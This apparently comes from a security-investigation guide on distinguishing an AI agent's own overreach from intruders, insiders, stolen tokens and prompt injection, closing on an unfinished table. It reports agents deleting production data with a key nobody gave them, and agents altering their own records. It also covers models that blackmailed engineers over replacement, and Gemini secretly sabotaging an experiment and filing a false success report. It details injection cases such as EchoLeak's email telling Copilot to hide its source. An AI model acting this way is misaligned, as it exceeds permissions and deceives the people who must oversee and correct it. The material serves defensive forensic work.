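Far fewer intrusions begin with a stolen credential. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts the share at 13%, compared with 31% for exploited flaws, in a set of 19,905 breaches. Mandiant's figure for 2025 was 9%, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* explains that Mandiant's percentages cover only investigations that identified how the intruder got in. These figures are compatible with CrowdStrike's high one because an intruder can enter through a flaw and collect credentials afterwards, as Volt Typhoon does.

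An investigator can't use any of these figures as the starting odds that an incident involved a thief rather than an agent. Verizon's 13% excludes breaches that the company classed as error or misuse, and Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data is confirmed. The PocketOS deletion would probably be excluded for both reasons.

### The two kinds of case compared

| | Intruder living off the land | Agent that oversteps by itself |
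|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Exploits a flaw or obtains a credential | Already has an account, or finds a key during a task |
| Operator | Usually a person at a keyboard, who hides | A model, working for someone the company can usually identify |
| Tools | Mostly built-in programs, with occasional malware | Built-in programs and other tools the agent can call |
| Concealment | Deletes logs, disguises files, hides behind other people's routers | Usually none |
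| Duration | Often weeks, sometimes years | Often a single session, though it may recur |
| Aim | Theft, disruption or access for later use | Completing a task |
| What ends it | Removing the intruder's access and resetting credentials | Stopping the agent and changing its permissions, instructions or software |

An agent incident and a living-off-the-land attack will look more alike than they are to an investigator who has only ordinary computer logs. Those logs record tools well, and the two cases are most similar in their tools. The biggest differences are in the operator and the aim, which the logs barely record.

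Over a long intrusion, an attacker's tools also differ somewhat from an agent's. CISA found that Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once inside, but in one network the group had installed a disguised program that relayed its traffic, and in others it had used Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. If a thorough search finds nothing of this kind, that is some evidence against a long intrusion, provided the records go back far enough.

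Agent incidents are often shorter than intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its detection in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and 122 days in espionage cases. Intruders using one backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90. By contrast, the request that deleted PocketOS's data took nine seconds. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, however, so a long incident doesn't rule out agents.

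The remedies also differ. CISA advises an organisation that suspects Volt Typhoon to assume the group has taken the whole account database, disconnect from the internet and reset everyone's password. PocketOS needed to revoke the exposed token, but a company-wide password reset would not have stopped the next agent from finding a key in another file.

### What carries over

Investigators need detailed logs of built-in tools in both cases. The joint guide warns that default settings don't record enough, and recommends sending logs to a central store where nobody can alter them. It notes that on Linux an ordinary user can edit their own command history, but not the system's audit log. An agent running under Dana's account could also edit her command history, so the audit log is the more reliable record of what the agent did.

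The order of commands is useful as well. The guide lists a text editor starting curl as one example of a suspicious sequence. Cursor's use of curl in the PocketOS case fits, so a rule based on this sequence might have flagged the deletion, but it might also have flagged a lot of Cursor's ordinary work.

A longer sequence of actions would tell an investigator more. On a normal day, a developer might hit an error, search for a token or open an unrelated file. In the PocketOS case, these steps came one after another just before the deletion, which is strong evidence that nobody had given the agent the token for this task.

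The guide also found that security teams often work apart from the IT staff who know what normal activity looks like. This applies at least as much to agents. A developer may be able to explain in a minute why an agent was working on a server, if the security team knows whom to ask.

### What does not carry over

When an intruder steals an account, there is a moment when someone else takes control of it. MITRE suggests looking for logins at unusual times, or from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between logins. An agent's account may never have been taken over, and an investigator who expects a takeover can keep looking for one indefinitely, because it could always have happened before the logs begin.

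A search that finds no takeover is stronger evidence that the agent acted alone if the logs would reveal most takeovers. Suppose the logs would reveal a takeover in 40% of thefts, and there is no takeover to find if the agent acted alone. The probability of finding none is then 0.6 under theft and 1 under the agent explanation, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 in favour of the agent explanation. If the logs would reveal 95% of takeovers, the ratio is 20.

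Investigators of these intrusions also expect a hidden person to be typing the commands. CISA quotes an industry report that some of Volt Typhoon's commands looked "exploratory or experimental" because the operators adjusted and repeated them. Codex similarly adjusted and repeated its commands when security software blocked its attempts to download Python. Repeated attempts may therefore come from an intruder learning about an unfamiliar network or from an agent responding to error messages. The person who gave the agent its task is often easy to find, but may not have expected the commands either.

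Quiet behaviour is also easy to misread, because an agent that goes quiet has usually finished or stopped. CISA interpreted Volt Typhoon's low activity as a sign that the group was keeping its access for later. It had good grounds, because the group had returned to the same victims over several years, selectively deleted logs, and probably copied one victim's account database from three domain controllers in four years. Agents can also conceal their activity, as those in the Hugging Face attack did when they altered their own records, but an investigator needs evidence of concealment beyond silence.

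The time of day causes a similar problem. CISA thinks Volt Typhoon may sometimes have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours so as not to set off alarms. If an investigator treated activity at night as suspicious and activity during the day as the work of a careful intruder, activity at any hour would suggest an intruder, and its timing would no longer be evidence.

### A database command at two in the morning

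Suppose a service account logs in to a domain controller at 02:10 and uses ntdsutil to take a snapshot of the account database. A minute later, a copy of the database appears in a temporary folder. The password was correct and the account had permission. CISA says a new copy in an unusual folder is often a sign that someone is preparing to steal the data.

An agent could leave the same records. An administrator might have asked it to check that the previous night's backup restores properly. The agent finds the backup missing, makes a new copy of the database to test instead, and leaves that copy in the temporary folder. The agent has done the job badly, because nobody asked it to put every user's hashed password where other programs might be able to read it.

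| Further evidence | Points to an intruder | Points to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the login came from | A machine or VPN connection new to this account | The machine where the agent normally runs |
| The agent trace | No matching tool call | The same command at the same time |
| What happened just before | Signs of an exploit, or theft of an administrator's password | A request to check the backup, then an error |
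| What happened to the copy | Someone compressed it and sent it to an unknown address | It stayed in the folder, and the agent mentioned it in its report |
| What happened to the logs | Someone cleared them | They are intact |
| Earlier months | The same copying on other domain controllers | Similar maintenance tasks |

The hour is nearly useless as evidence here because companies often schedule maintenance overnight. The command is more informative. According to the joint guide, such snapshots may be rare in a typical company, which is a good reason to investigate. But an agent improvising after an error may also run rare commands.

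The agent trace is likely to be the most useful evidence. Suppose a matching tool call would appear in 95% of cases where the agent ran the command, but in only 1% of cases where an intruder logged in directly. A match would then favour the agent over an intruder as the source of the command by 95 to 1, provided neither could have altered the trace. The investigator would still need to find the administrator's request and check what else the agent read, in case an attacker had supplied the instruction.

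Signs of an exploit are weaker evidence than they appear, because an intruder and a clumsy agent can be on the same machine at the same time, as the Huntress case showed. The investigator would need to connect the exploit to the login in question.

Even if the agent made the copy by mistake, somebody else may have taken it from the folder. The guide advises resetting every user's password if an organisation suspects that the database has left the network, so the investigator should use the records recommended for catching intruders to check who opened the file.

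The comparison is most useful when an agent runs commands on a company's own machines, where the company can collect these records. It is less useful for a case like PocketOS, where the damage came from one request to an outside provider that kept its own log. In either case, methods for tracing intruders can help investigators work out what the account did, but not whether anyone had asked the agent to do it.

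## How similar is an agent incident to an insider case?

Investigators of insider cases already know that the access was legitimate, so they don't need to look for a break-in. They ask whether the person had a valid reason for what they did. The same question remains in the PocketOS case.

Much of the standard guidance comes from the CERT insider-threat programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected more than 3,000 incidents since 2001. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider as a person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. It defines an insider threat as the potential for that person to use the access to harm the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally", and a malicious insider as one with "intent to harm".

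*Unintentional Insider Threat Contributing Factors Observables and Mitigation Strategies* defines an unintentional insider as someone with authorised access who, without malicious intent, acts or fails to act and unwittingly causes harm or makes serious harm much more likely. MITRE's *Our Approach* divides these insiders into the negligent, the mistaken and the outsmarted, because calling them all negligent implies blame.

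Some agents fit neither definition. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that it was outside their tasks, so they did not act unwittingly. But they seem to have been trying to get past a test, and nobody has shown that they intended harm.

The definitions also assume that an insider is human. Gardner and colleagues define a workforce member as "a human person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, yet most American insider rules refer to "a person" or to personnel. CISA updated its insider guide in September 2026, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new AI material covers the use of AI to deceive employees, not agents that act as insiders.

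### How an insider investigation works

Gardner and colleagues describe a systems administrator at a company that managed prescription benefits. She feared she would be laid off, so she planted a logic bomb, which is code that does damage when certain conditions are met. She kept her job but left the code in place. When it failed to go off on the intended day, she corrected the error. A colleague found the bomb while investigating a system fault, before it could destroy information on more than 70 servers. She received a 30-month prison sentence.

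An investigator of this case would have four main questions:

- **Opportunity:** who was able to change that code?
- **Purpose:** did anyone's assigned work require the change?
- **Policy:** did the company's rules forbid it, or require a second person's approval?
- **History:** did anything in the person's circumstances explain it?

The rumours of layoffs suggest a motive, but the correction is better evidence of intent. Someone who had added the code by accident would have had no reason to make it work.

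To answer such questions, Gardner and colleagues recommend 25 technical sources, such as login and email records, and 15 non-technical ones, including personnel files, background checks, disciplinary records, performance reviews and company credit-card records. The guide recommends reviewing at least the previous 90 days of a person's activity when they resign, because malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving. The most common stressors in CERT's collection are termination, with 375 incidents, and resignation, with 245.

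CERT's collection contains only incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. An agent can't be a defendant, so an agent incident would be included only if a court held a person responsible for it.

### What carries over to agents

Of the questions investigators ask in an insider case, the one about purpose applies best to an agent incident. As Sharad notes, neither identity nor authorisation shows whether anyone expected an action. Insider investigators check this by comparing help-desk tickets, which record the work that people asked for, with the changes that administrators made.

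The same comparison works for an agent. Suppose a ticket asks Dana's agent to repair a login in the staging environment. The agent reads the configuration, edits one line, runs the tests and deletes a storage volume. An investigator can connect the first three steps to the ticket, but not the deletion, and so should ask Dana about it. The deletion may still have been within the agent's task authority, since repairs sometimes involve deleting things and tickets are often brief.

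Opportunity carries over too, and the investigator can assess it by listing the people, agents and other programs that could have used the token. Policy needs more care. A company can reasonably assume that an employee who signed a rule against deleting production data knows it, but an agent has no general knowledge of the company's rules, so the investigator has to check whether the rule was in the text the model received before it acted. This was also the open question in the OpenClaw email deletions.

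### The experiments behind the talk of AI insiders

Much of the comparison's popularity comes from "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. In the best-known scenario, a model working at a fictional company had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Models often responded by threatening to reveal the affair.

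Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. The scenarios included corporate espionage as well as blackmail. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* explains that the models had harmless business goals but faced either a threat to their existence or a conflict with the company's direction. Nobody asked them to commit sabotage. The highest blackmail rate was 96%, according to Nolan's (2025) *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes that figure to Claude Opus 4.

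That 96% is a share of test runs in a scenario designed to produce such behaviour. It doesn't measure how often deployed agents do this, so an investigator can't use it as a starting probability. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* reports that Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of the behaviour in real deployments and advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight. The experiments do establish that a model can take a harmful action on purpose, in the ordinary sense of working towards it step by step, without an attacker, so ruling out an attacker doesn't show that the harm was accidental.

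Anthropic says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same tests, with no blackmail at all. However, in a passage Willison quotes from the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic declines to report full results for these scenarios. The model had often written that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

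Training can also improve a model's test score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in tests after training on similar artificial scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic reports that teaching models the reasons for good conduct works better, but acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

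If a model never mentions being tested, that also doesn't show it was unaware of the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, searched models' output for any mention of a test. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the evaluators could not see its reasoning.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, an agent at a fictional AI project has to run an experiment to which it has previously objected, because it thinks the experiment will stop a model from being able to withdraw consent. The researchers ran this 20 times with each of 12 models:

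| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Intervened without permission but told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| The other ten models | 0 of 200 | 2 to 13 of 20, depending on the model |

Open interference was therefore common, while secret interference came almost entirely from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also suspected it was being tested more often than any other model did, in 12 of its 20 runs. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

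Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing a few of the models, so they warn against using the figures to rank models. A low rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail.

### What doesn't carry over

Chu describes an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that passes its tests but acts against people's intentions in new situations because training gave it slightly wrong goals. Chu calls the analogy with a human insider "precise" because the most dangerous employees also pass audits and do valuable work. The analogy is fair for prevention, since good conduct under inspection doesn't guarantee good conduct later in either case. It is less helpful after an incident, when the investigator needs evidence that exists for employees but mostly doesn't for agents.

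An agent has no salary, debts, career or previous employer, so personnel files and credit-card records are of little use. It also has no grievance in the usual sense, though the Gemini runs complicate this. The agent's instructions said it had worked on the project for two months. In the team's messages, it found its own earlier objections and a note from the project lead restricting where it could post. An investigator would call that a grievance if the agent were an employee, but this whole history was text that the researchers had written and the agent read at the start of the session.

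The agent had no former colleagues to interview, but whatever served as a grievance was in the files, where an investigator could read exactly what the agent had read. Another copy of the model without those files would not have had that history.

An agent's past conduct is also a poorer guide than an employee's. An investigator can learn something about an accountant from the fact that he has falsified records before. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a fictional founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to send investors notices containing a misleading figure. In one run it sent the notices and later removed the record of a suspicious payment at his request. In another it refused to send them. In a third it sent them, then warned the lawyer and the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The model and scenario were the same in all three runs, but what happened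 along the way differed. An agent's record on other jobs is therefore weak evidence unless the model version, instructions and tools were nearly the same.

Insider investigators rely on the fact that an employee can be in only one place at a time. Gardner and colleagues suggest comparing logins with door-badge records. A local login under Dana's name when she isn't in the building suggests that someone else is using her account. If Dana leaves an agent running on her office computer, the check will raise an alarm every evening. The alarm correctly shows that she isn't at the keyboard, but she may have asked for the work. Several copies of the agent may also be working under her name at once. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and investigators could not have treated them as one employee with one plan.

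Interviews fail in agent incidents because the model has no memory of the session apart from the text it is given. An employee may lie about what happened on Friday afternoon, but she was there and can remember it. A model questioned on Monday generates a new answer from the text in front of it. If that text includes Friday's session, the model can use it as evidence, but so can the investigator. If it doesn't, the model may still produce a fluent explanation, which can suggest where to look but isn't a witness's account.

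### Can something observable replace intent?

Insider investigations depend on establishing intent, which distinguishes a saboteur from a careless colleague. With an agent, an investigator can make some progress by asking instead what instruction the agent had, what goal it wrote down before acting, and what it did next. The investigator can answer these questions without deciding whether a model has intentions in the human sense.

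Lynch and colleagues judge their transcripts in a similar way. They look at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. Their clearest Gemini transcript shows how much this can establish:

1. The instruction was to run the approved experiment.
2. Before acting, the agent wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team, and that the key was "to intervene subtly".
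3. It could have refused openly, but it planted a file that made the experiment do nothing.
4. While preparing its report, it considered mentioning the change and decided against it. The report described a routine success.

The agent admitted the change only when the project lead asked about it directly. An investigator could safely report that the agent knowingly departed from its instructions and concealed having done so, because its reasoning, action and report all support that conclusion. The later admission adds little to this evidence.

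Most cases won't be this clear. Lynch and colleagues treat a model's written reasoning with caution, and it can also be missing. In the run where GPT-5.5 removed the payment record, it never wrote that it was concealing fraud. The neighbouring run shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so this time. This finding is weaker than the one about Gemini, and an investigator should report it as such.

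In the PocketOS case, the published accounts support only the first part of the finding, that the agent departed from its task. Judging whether it did so knowingly would require what it wrote before the call, which has not been published. The agent later claimed that it had mistaken the target, but even if that is true, it would not explain why the agent used a key that nobody had given it.

Replacing intent in this way works for describing what an agent did, but the question of human intent remains, since an employee may have steered the agent towards the harm.

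### When the account is treated as the person

The British Post Office prosecuted people based on records kept under their user accounts. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch had less money than it should, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall and often treated it as theft.

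Hundreds of people were wrongly accused of theft and fraud because of faults in the Horizon IT system, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number wrongfully prosecuted at about 1,000. Many more had shortfalls, and the Horizon Shortfall Scheme had received 12,463 eligible claims by its deadline of 31 January 2026, according to the Post Office's *Over 12,400 eligible Horizon Shortfall Scheme claims received before scheme closure*. Before that deadline, the Post Office's chair said in *We apologise unreservedly* that all the compensation schemes together had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

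In *Bates v Post Office* (December 2019), the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults capable of causing shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The first volume of the inquiry's final report covers compensation and the human impact (summarised in Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025), and the rest has been delayed again (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*). Even so, the first volume concluded that senior people should have known Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, 2025).

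An investigator would expect to see a recorded shortfall whether a subpostmaster had stolen money or the software had miscalculated the balance, so the record alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Evidence that could distinguish them includes stolen money in the subpostmaster's possession, the same error at other branches, and a log of remote changes.

Searching the person's history can make this kind of mistake worse. Financial problems are among the five most common stressors CERT identifies, and an investigator might see them as a motive for theft. But if a subpostmaster used her savings to cover a false shortfall, the shortfall could have caused her financial problems.

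Dana is in a similar position if her employer reads "dana@example.com" in the log and looks no further. If she resigned last month or had a poor performance review, the deletion will look like revenge. The investigator should find out what else could act under her name before anyone examines her motives.

The parallel with Horizon is limited, however. Horizon could show a loss when no money was missing, whereas Dana's storage volume is gone. The log may correctly record the time, the target and the credential, and omit only who or what used the credential. Subpostmasters had to use Horizon and could not see or prevent remote changes, but Dana may have chosen to run the agent and given it a token that could delete production data. If so, she could bear some responsibility for the loss even though she never asked for the deletion.

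## When every credential is valid, can there still be an attacker?

Suppose the log of the deleted storage volume does have an actor field, and it shows Dana's agent. Her employer could then make the opposite of the Post Office's mistake by recording an agent error and closing the case. The actor field doesn't rule out planted text, a stolen token or an employee who steered the agent.

The usual remedy for an agent error is to restore the data and correct the agent's settings. If an attacker caused the error, those steps don't remove planted text that the next agent will read, revoke a stolen token that may still work, or close a malicious employee's account.

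Checking for an attacker usually costs less than missing one. Suppose the investigator estimates a 5% chance of an attacker, the checks cost $3,000, and missing an attacker would cost $400,000 on average. The expected loss from not checking is 5% of $400,000, or $20,000, so the checks would cover their cost if they detected just 15% of attackers.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In the late 1970s, customers of the computing company Tymshare shared one machine and paid for what they used. They could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name the file where it should save its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user entered the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

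Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and "no way to keep them apart". The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler could write to it, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

The compiler overwrote the file because of what the user typed. A record of file changes would have shown only that the compiler overwrote a file it had permission to overwrite, which looks like a fault in the compiler. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, and the file change would have been the same either way.

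An agent can become a confused deputy just by reading. It works with its user's permissions and receives both the user's instructions and a stranger's email as text. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This attacker may need no account, whereas Hardy's user had to be a customer who could run the compiler. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the code-security company Semgrep expects agents to multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates".

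Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by letting the compiler declare whose authority it was using for each request. Logging such declarations would help an investigator, but an agent that mistook an attacker's sentence for its user's would presumably declare the user's authority.

#### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an early demonstration of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security sent an email whose instructions looked like an ordinary business request. When the user later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image link with confidential data in its address. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server and showed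 the user only a broken image.

This attack needed no malicious file or stolen password. The image request went through a Microsoft Teams service, so a search of the company's network records for strange domains might have found only Microsoft's. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so a saved copy of the question and answer would not have revealed the source. The decisive trace was the email's text in the material Copilot gave the model before it answered.

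An investigator who assumed agent error could have reported that Copilot had put confidential data into a faulty link. That report would have been accurate but incomplete, and nobody would then have searched other mailboxes for the email that made Copilot do this.

Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before its public disclosure in June. EchoLeak shows that the method worked and what evidence it would leave, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

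The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer and their company's monitoring might have no record of it. An investigator would have to ask OpenAI for the evidence.

#### Cline

In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports posted on its GitHub page. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, says that any GitHub user could post a report and that the agent could run commands. A user could therefore take control of the agent by putting instructions in a report's title. The agent had no permission to publish software, but whoever controlled it could get into the publishing process and steal the tokens used there.

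Security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026. He got no useful reply and made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one working.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the agent software from the email-deletion case. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though some people may have downloaded it more than once. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

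A malware sweep of a victim's machine would have found nothing, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline's main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. An investigator might well have concluded that the developer had installed OpenClaw, or that a coding agent had installed it while working on something else. Cline found the evidence against both explanations by comparing the two releases, which showed an added line in the package's settings file that installed OpenClaw automatically.

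Cline also checked that each published version of its editor extension matched a recorded run of its own release process. This check helps detect the use of a stolen publishing token, because a thief's release has no matching run.

The evidence for the prompt injection is weaker than the evidence for the misused token. In *Clinejection*, Khan points to odd failures in Cline's overnight releases between 31 January and 3 February, which showed a distinctive sign of an attack tool he had written. He called the report-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. Neither he nor Rizwan quotes the attacker's text. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* still treats the injection as established. It probably happened, but confirming it would require an agent trace showing a report title that contained the instruction and a tool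 call that carried it out.

Cline's experience also shows the danger of closing a case early. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline, and he passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every token, that an audit had found no unauthorised releases, and that users needed to do nothing. The audit was correct about past releases, but it couldn't rule out that someone had a copy of a token, and the altered release appeared six days after Cline's reply.

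#### When the text is public, and when there is no planted text

In a May 2026 theft, a public Morse code post on X led two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an OECD summary labeled as AI-generated. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that nobody had compromised the wallet's private key, so a search for a stolen key would have found nothing. The transfer record alone would suggest that an agent had given money away by mistake. The poster can delete the post, so an investigator needs to save a copy early.

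Text planted to manipulate AI agents is becoming a common hazard. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October, Mascellino reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants (2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

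Agents will sometimes read planted instructions and ignore them, so finding such instructions in a trace doesn't prove that they caused the harm. They are much stronger evidence if they ask for the very action the agent took. Suppose a complete trace contains some planted text in 95% of cases where injection caused the damage, and in 5% of cases where the agent erred by itself. Finding planted text then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of injection. If text asking for the agent's exact action also appears in 95% of injection cases, but in only one in 1,000 cases of agent error, finding it has a likelihood ratio of 950.

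An attacker can also exploit a confused deputy with a direct request. In late May 2026, people took over Instagram accounts by telling Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address on file, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Meta put the number of stolen accounts at over 20,000 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). The Decoder calls this prompt injection, but the attackers wrote to the assistant directly and planted nothing in material it was reading.

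Meta had built the assistant to change addresses and reset passwords, so each change could pass for a support error. The choice of accounts is harder to explain as a series of errors. The attackers took over the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, along with very short usernames, which have a high resale price and which they resold on Telegram.

### A stolen agent token

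Salesloft, a sales-software company, runs an AI chat agent called Drift. Its customers had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025, outsiders used stolen copies of these tokens to export data from one company's Salesforce system after another. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

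*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes thefts investigated by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant. Between at least 8 and 18 August, the thieves ran queries that counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys. They also deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived.

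A conventional list of indicators was useful here because the thieves, although they had a genuine token, used it from their own machines with their own software. Google published 20 network addresses, 18 of which were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A chat service has little reason to connect through Tor. Google also published four strings that client software sends to identify itself. Two belong to common Python libraries and would match many legitimate programs, but "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" is much more distinctive, and Google labels it malicious.

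Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes an investigation at one affected organisation where the activity resembled routine automation and blended in with the traffic expected from such connections. Both accounts can be right, because an integration that reads customer records all day will make queries much like a thief's. An investigator who checked only what the account had read could easily have missed the theft, but the addresses and client software revealed it.

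If an investigator at one of these companies had seen Drift's account export thousands of support cases and assumed the chat agent was collecting more than it needed, they might only have limited what Drift could read. The thieves would still have had copies of any passwords and keys that customers had put in support messages. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted these, and advised companies to search the exposed data for credentials and replace any they found. According to the law firm MWE's client note, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, some affected companies thought the thieves also wanted customers' contact and support details for later attacks.

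That investigator might also have checked only Salesforce. On 28 August, Google announced that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

MWE says Salesloft confirmed that the thieves had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens. Because the entry had taken place at a supplier months before, a customer could have searched its own systems perfectly and found no break-in, and that result would not have been evidence against theft.

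The best test would have been to look for matching tool calls in Drift's own records. But the thieves had been inside its maker's systems, so somebody would first have had to check that they couldn't alter those records.

### An authorised person who steers the agent

Unit 42's report describes an insider who used their company's AI assistant to prepare an attack. They asked it about internal systems and had it write a script for a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system until it stops responding. The assistant also helped them with errors as they came up. Unit 42 thinks the insider probably couldn't have attacked the company's core systems as effectively without it.

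The blog post *Agentic AI in the enterprise* gives a more dramatic version. It says that in a Unit 42 engagement in April 2026, an employee steered an assistant into collecting records that the employee's own account could not open. It adds that investigators could reconstruct such cases only because the company had switched on detailed prompt logging months earlier. Unit 42's description of its case mentions neither the records nor the logging. The April date also conflicts with Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, which says the report came out in February.

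The blog's version would repeat the case of Hardy's compiler, in which a user borrowed a program's greater access. Companies may well meet such cases, but Unit 42's account is not evidence of one. Unit 42 doesn't say that the assistant ran the script, so the assistant may only have helped, and the employee may have done the rest.

Unit 42 attributes its findings to forensic analysis but doesn't say which records it used. The analysts presumably had the conversation or something close to it, since they could tell that somebody asked for research, then a script, then corrections. Most of those requests could be innocent by themselves. Engineers ask how internal systems work, and they write scripts that flood a server with traffic to test its capacity. The order of the requests and the persistence are stronger evidence of intent. Someone who keeps repairing an attack script wants it to work,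 as the administrator did when she corrected her logic bomb.

An investigator who assumed agent error might have found the script and reported that the assistant's safeguards had failed. That criticism could be fair, but the employee would still be at work and would know more about the core systems.

This kind of case is easy to miss because the agent may follow its instructions exactly. If Dana tells her agent to delete the production volume and it does, the trace shows that the agent did what she asked. The conflict is between Dana and her employer. The investigator still has to find out whether she meant to cause damage or had the wrong volume in mind, as in an ordinary insider investigation.

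A careful insider could also plant the instruction in a file for the agent to find, so that it looks like an outsider's prompt injection. The investigator should therefore find out who wrote any planted text, for example from the file's version history.

Sometimes an insider consults an outside chatbot instead of the company's agent. DTEX, which sells insider-monitoring software, describes a network specialist who used public chat services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to learn how to bypass security and take data out. The company's agent trace would contain none of those questions. Human resources confirmed that the specialist was on a performance plan and likely to leave. After Horizon, nobody should treat those facts alone as strong evidence, but the questions are good evidence of what the specialist was planning.

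### What separates each route from an agent's own error

Knowing that an agent could do more than its task required is almost no help in determining whether an attacker was involved, because excessive permissions are so common. Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 identities in cloud accounts and found that 99% of the users, roles and services had them.

One route can also lead to another, as at Cline, where a prompt injection probably led to a stolen token. Investigators who find one route therefore still have reason to look for the others.

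| Route | What it has in common with an unprompted error | What separates it from one |
|---|---|---|
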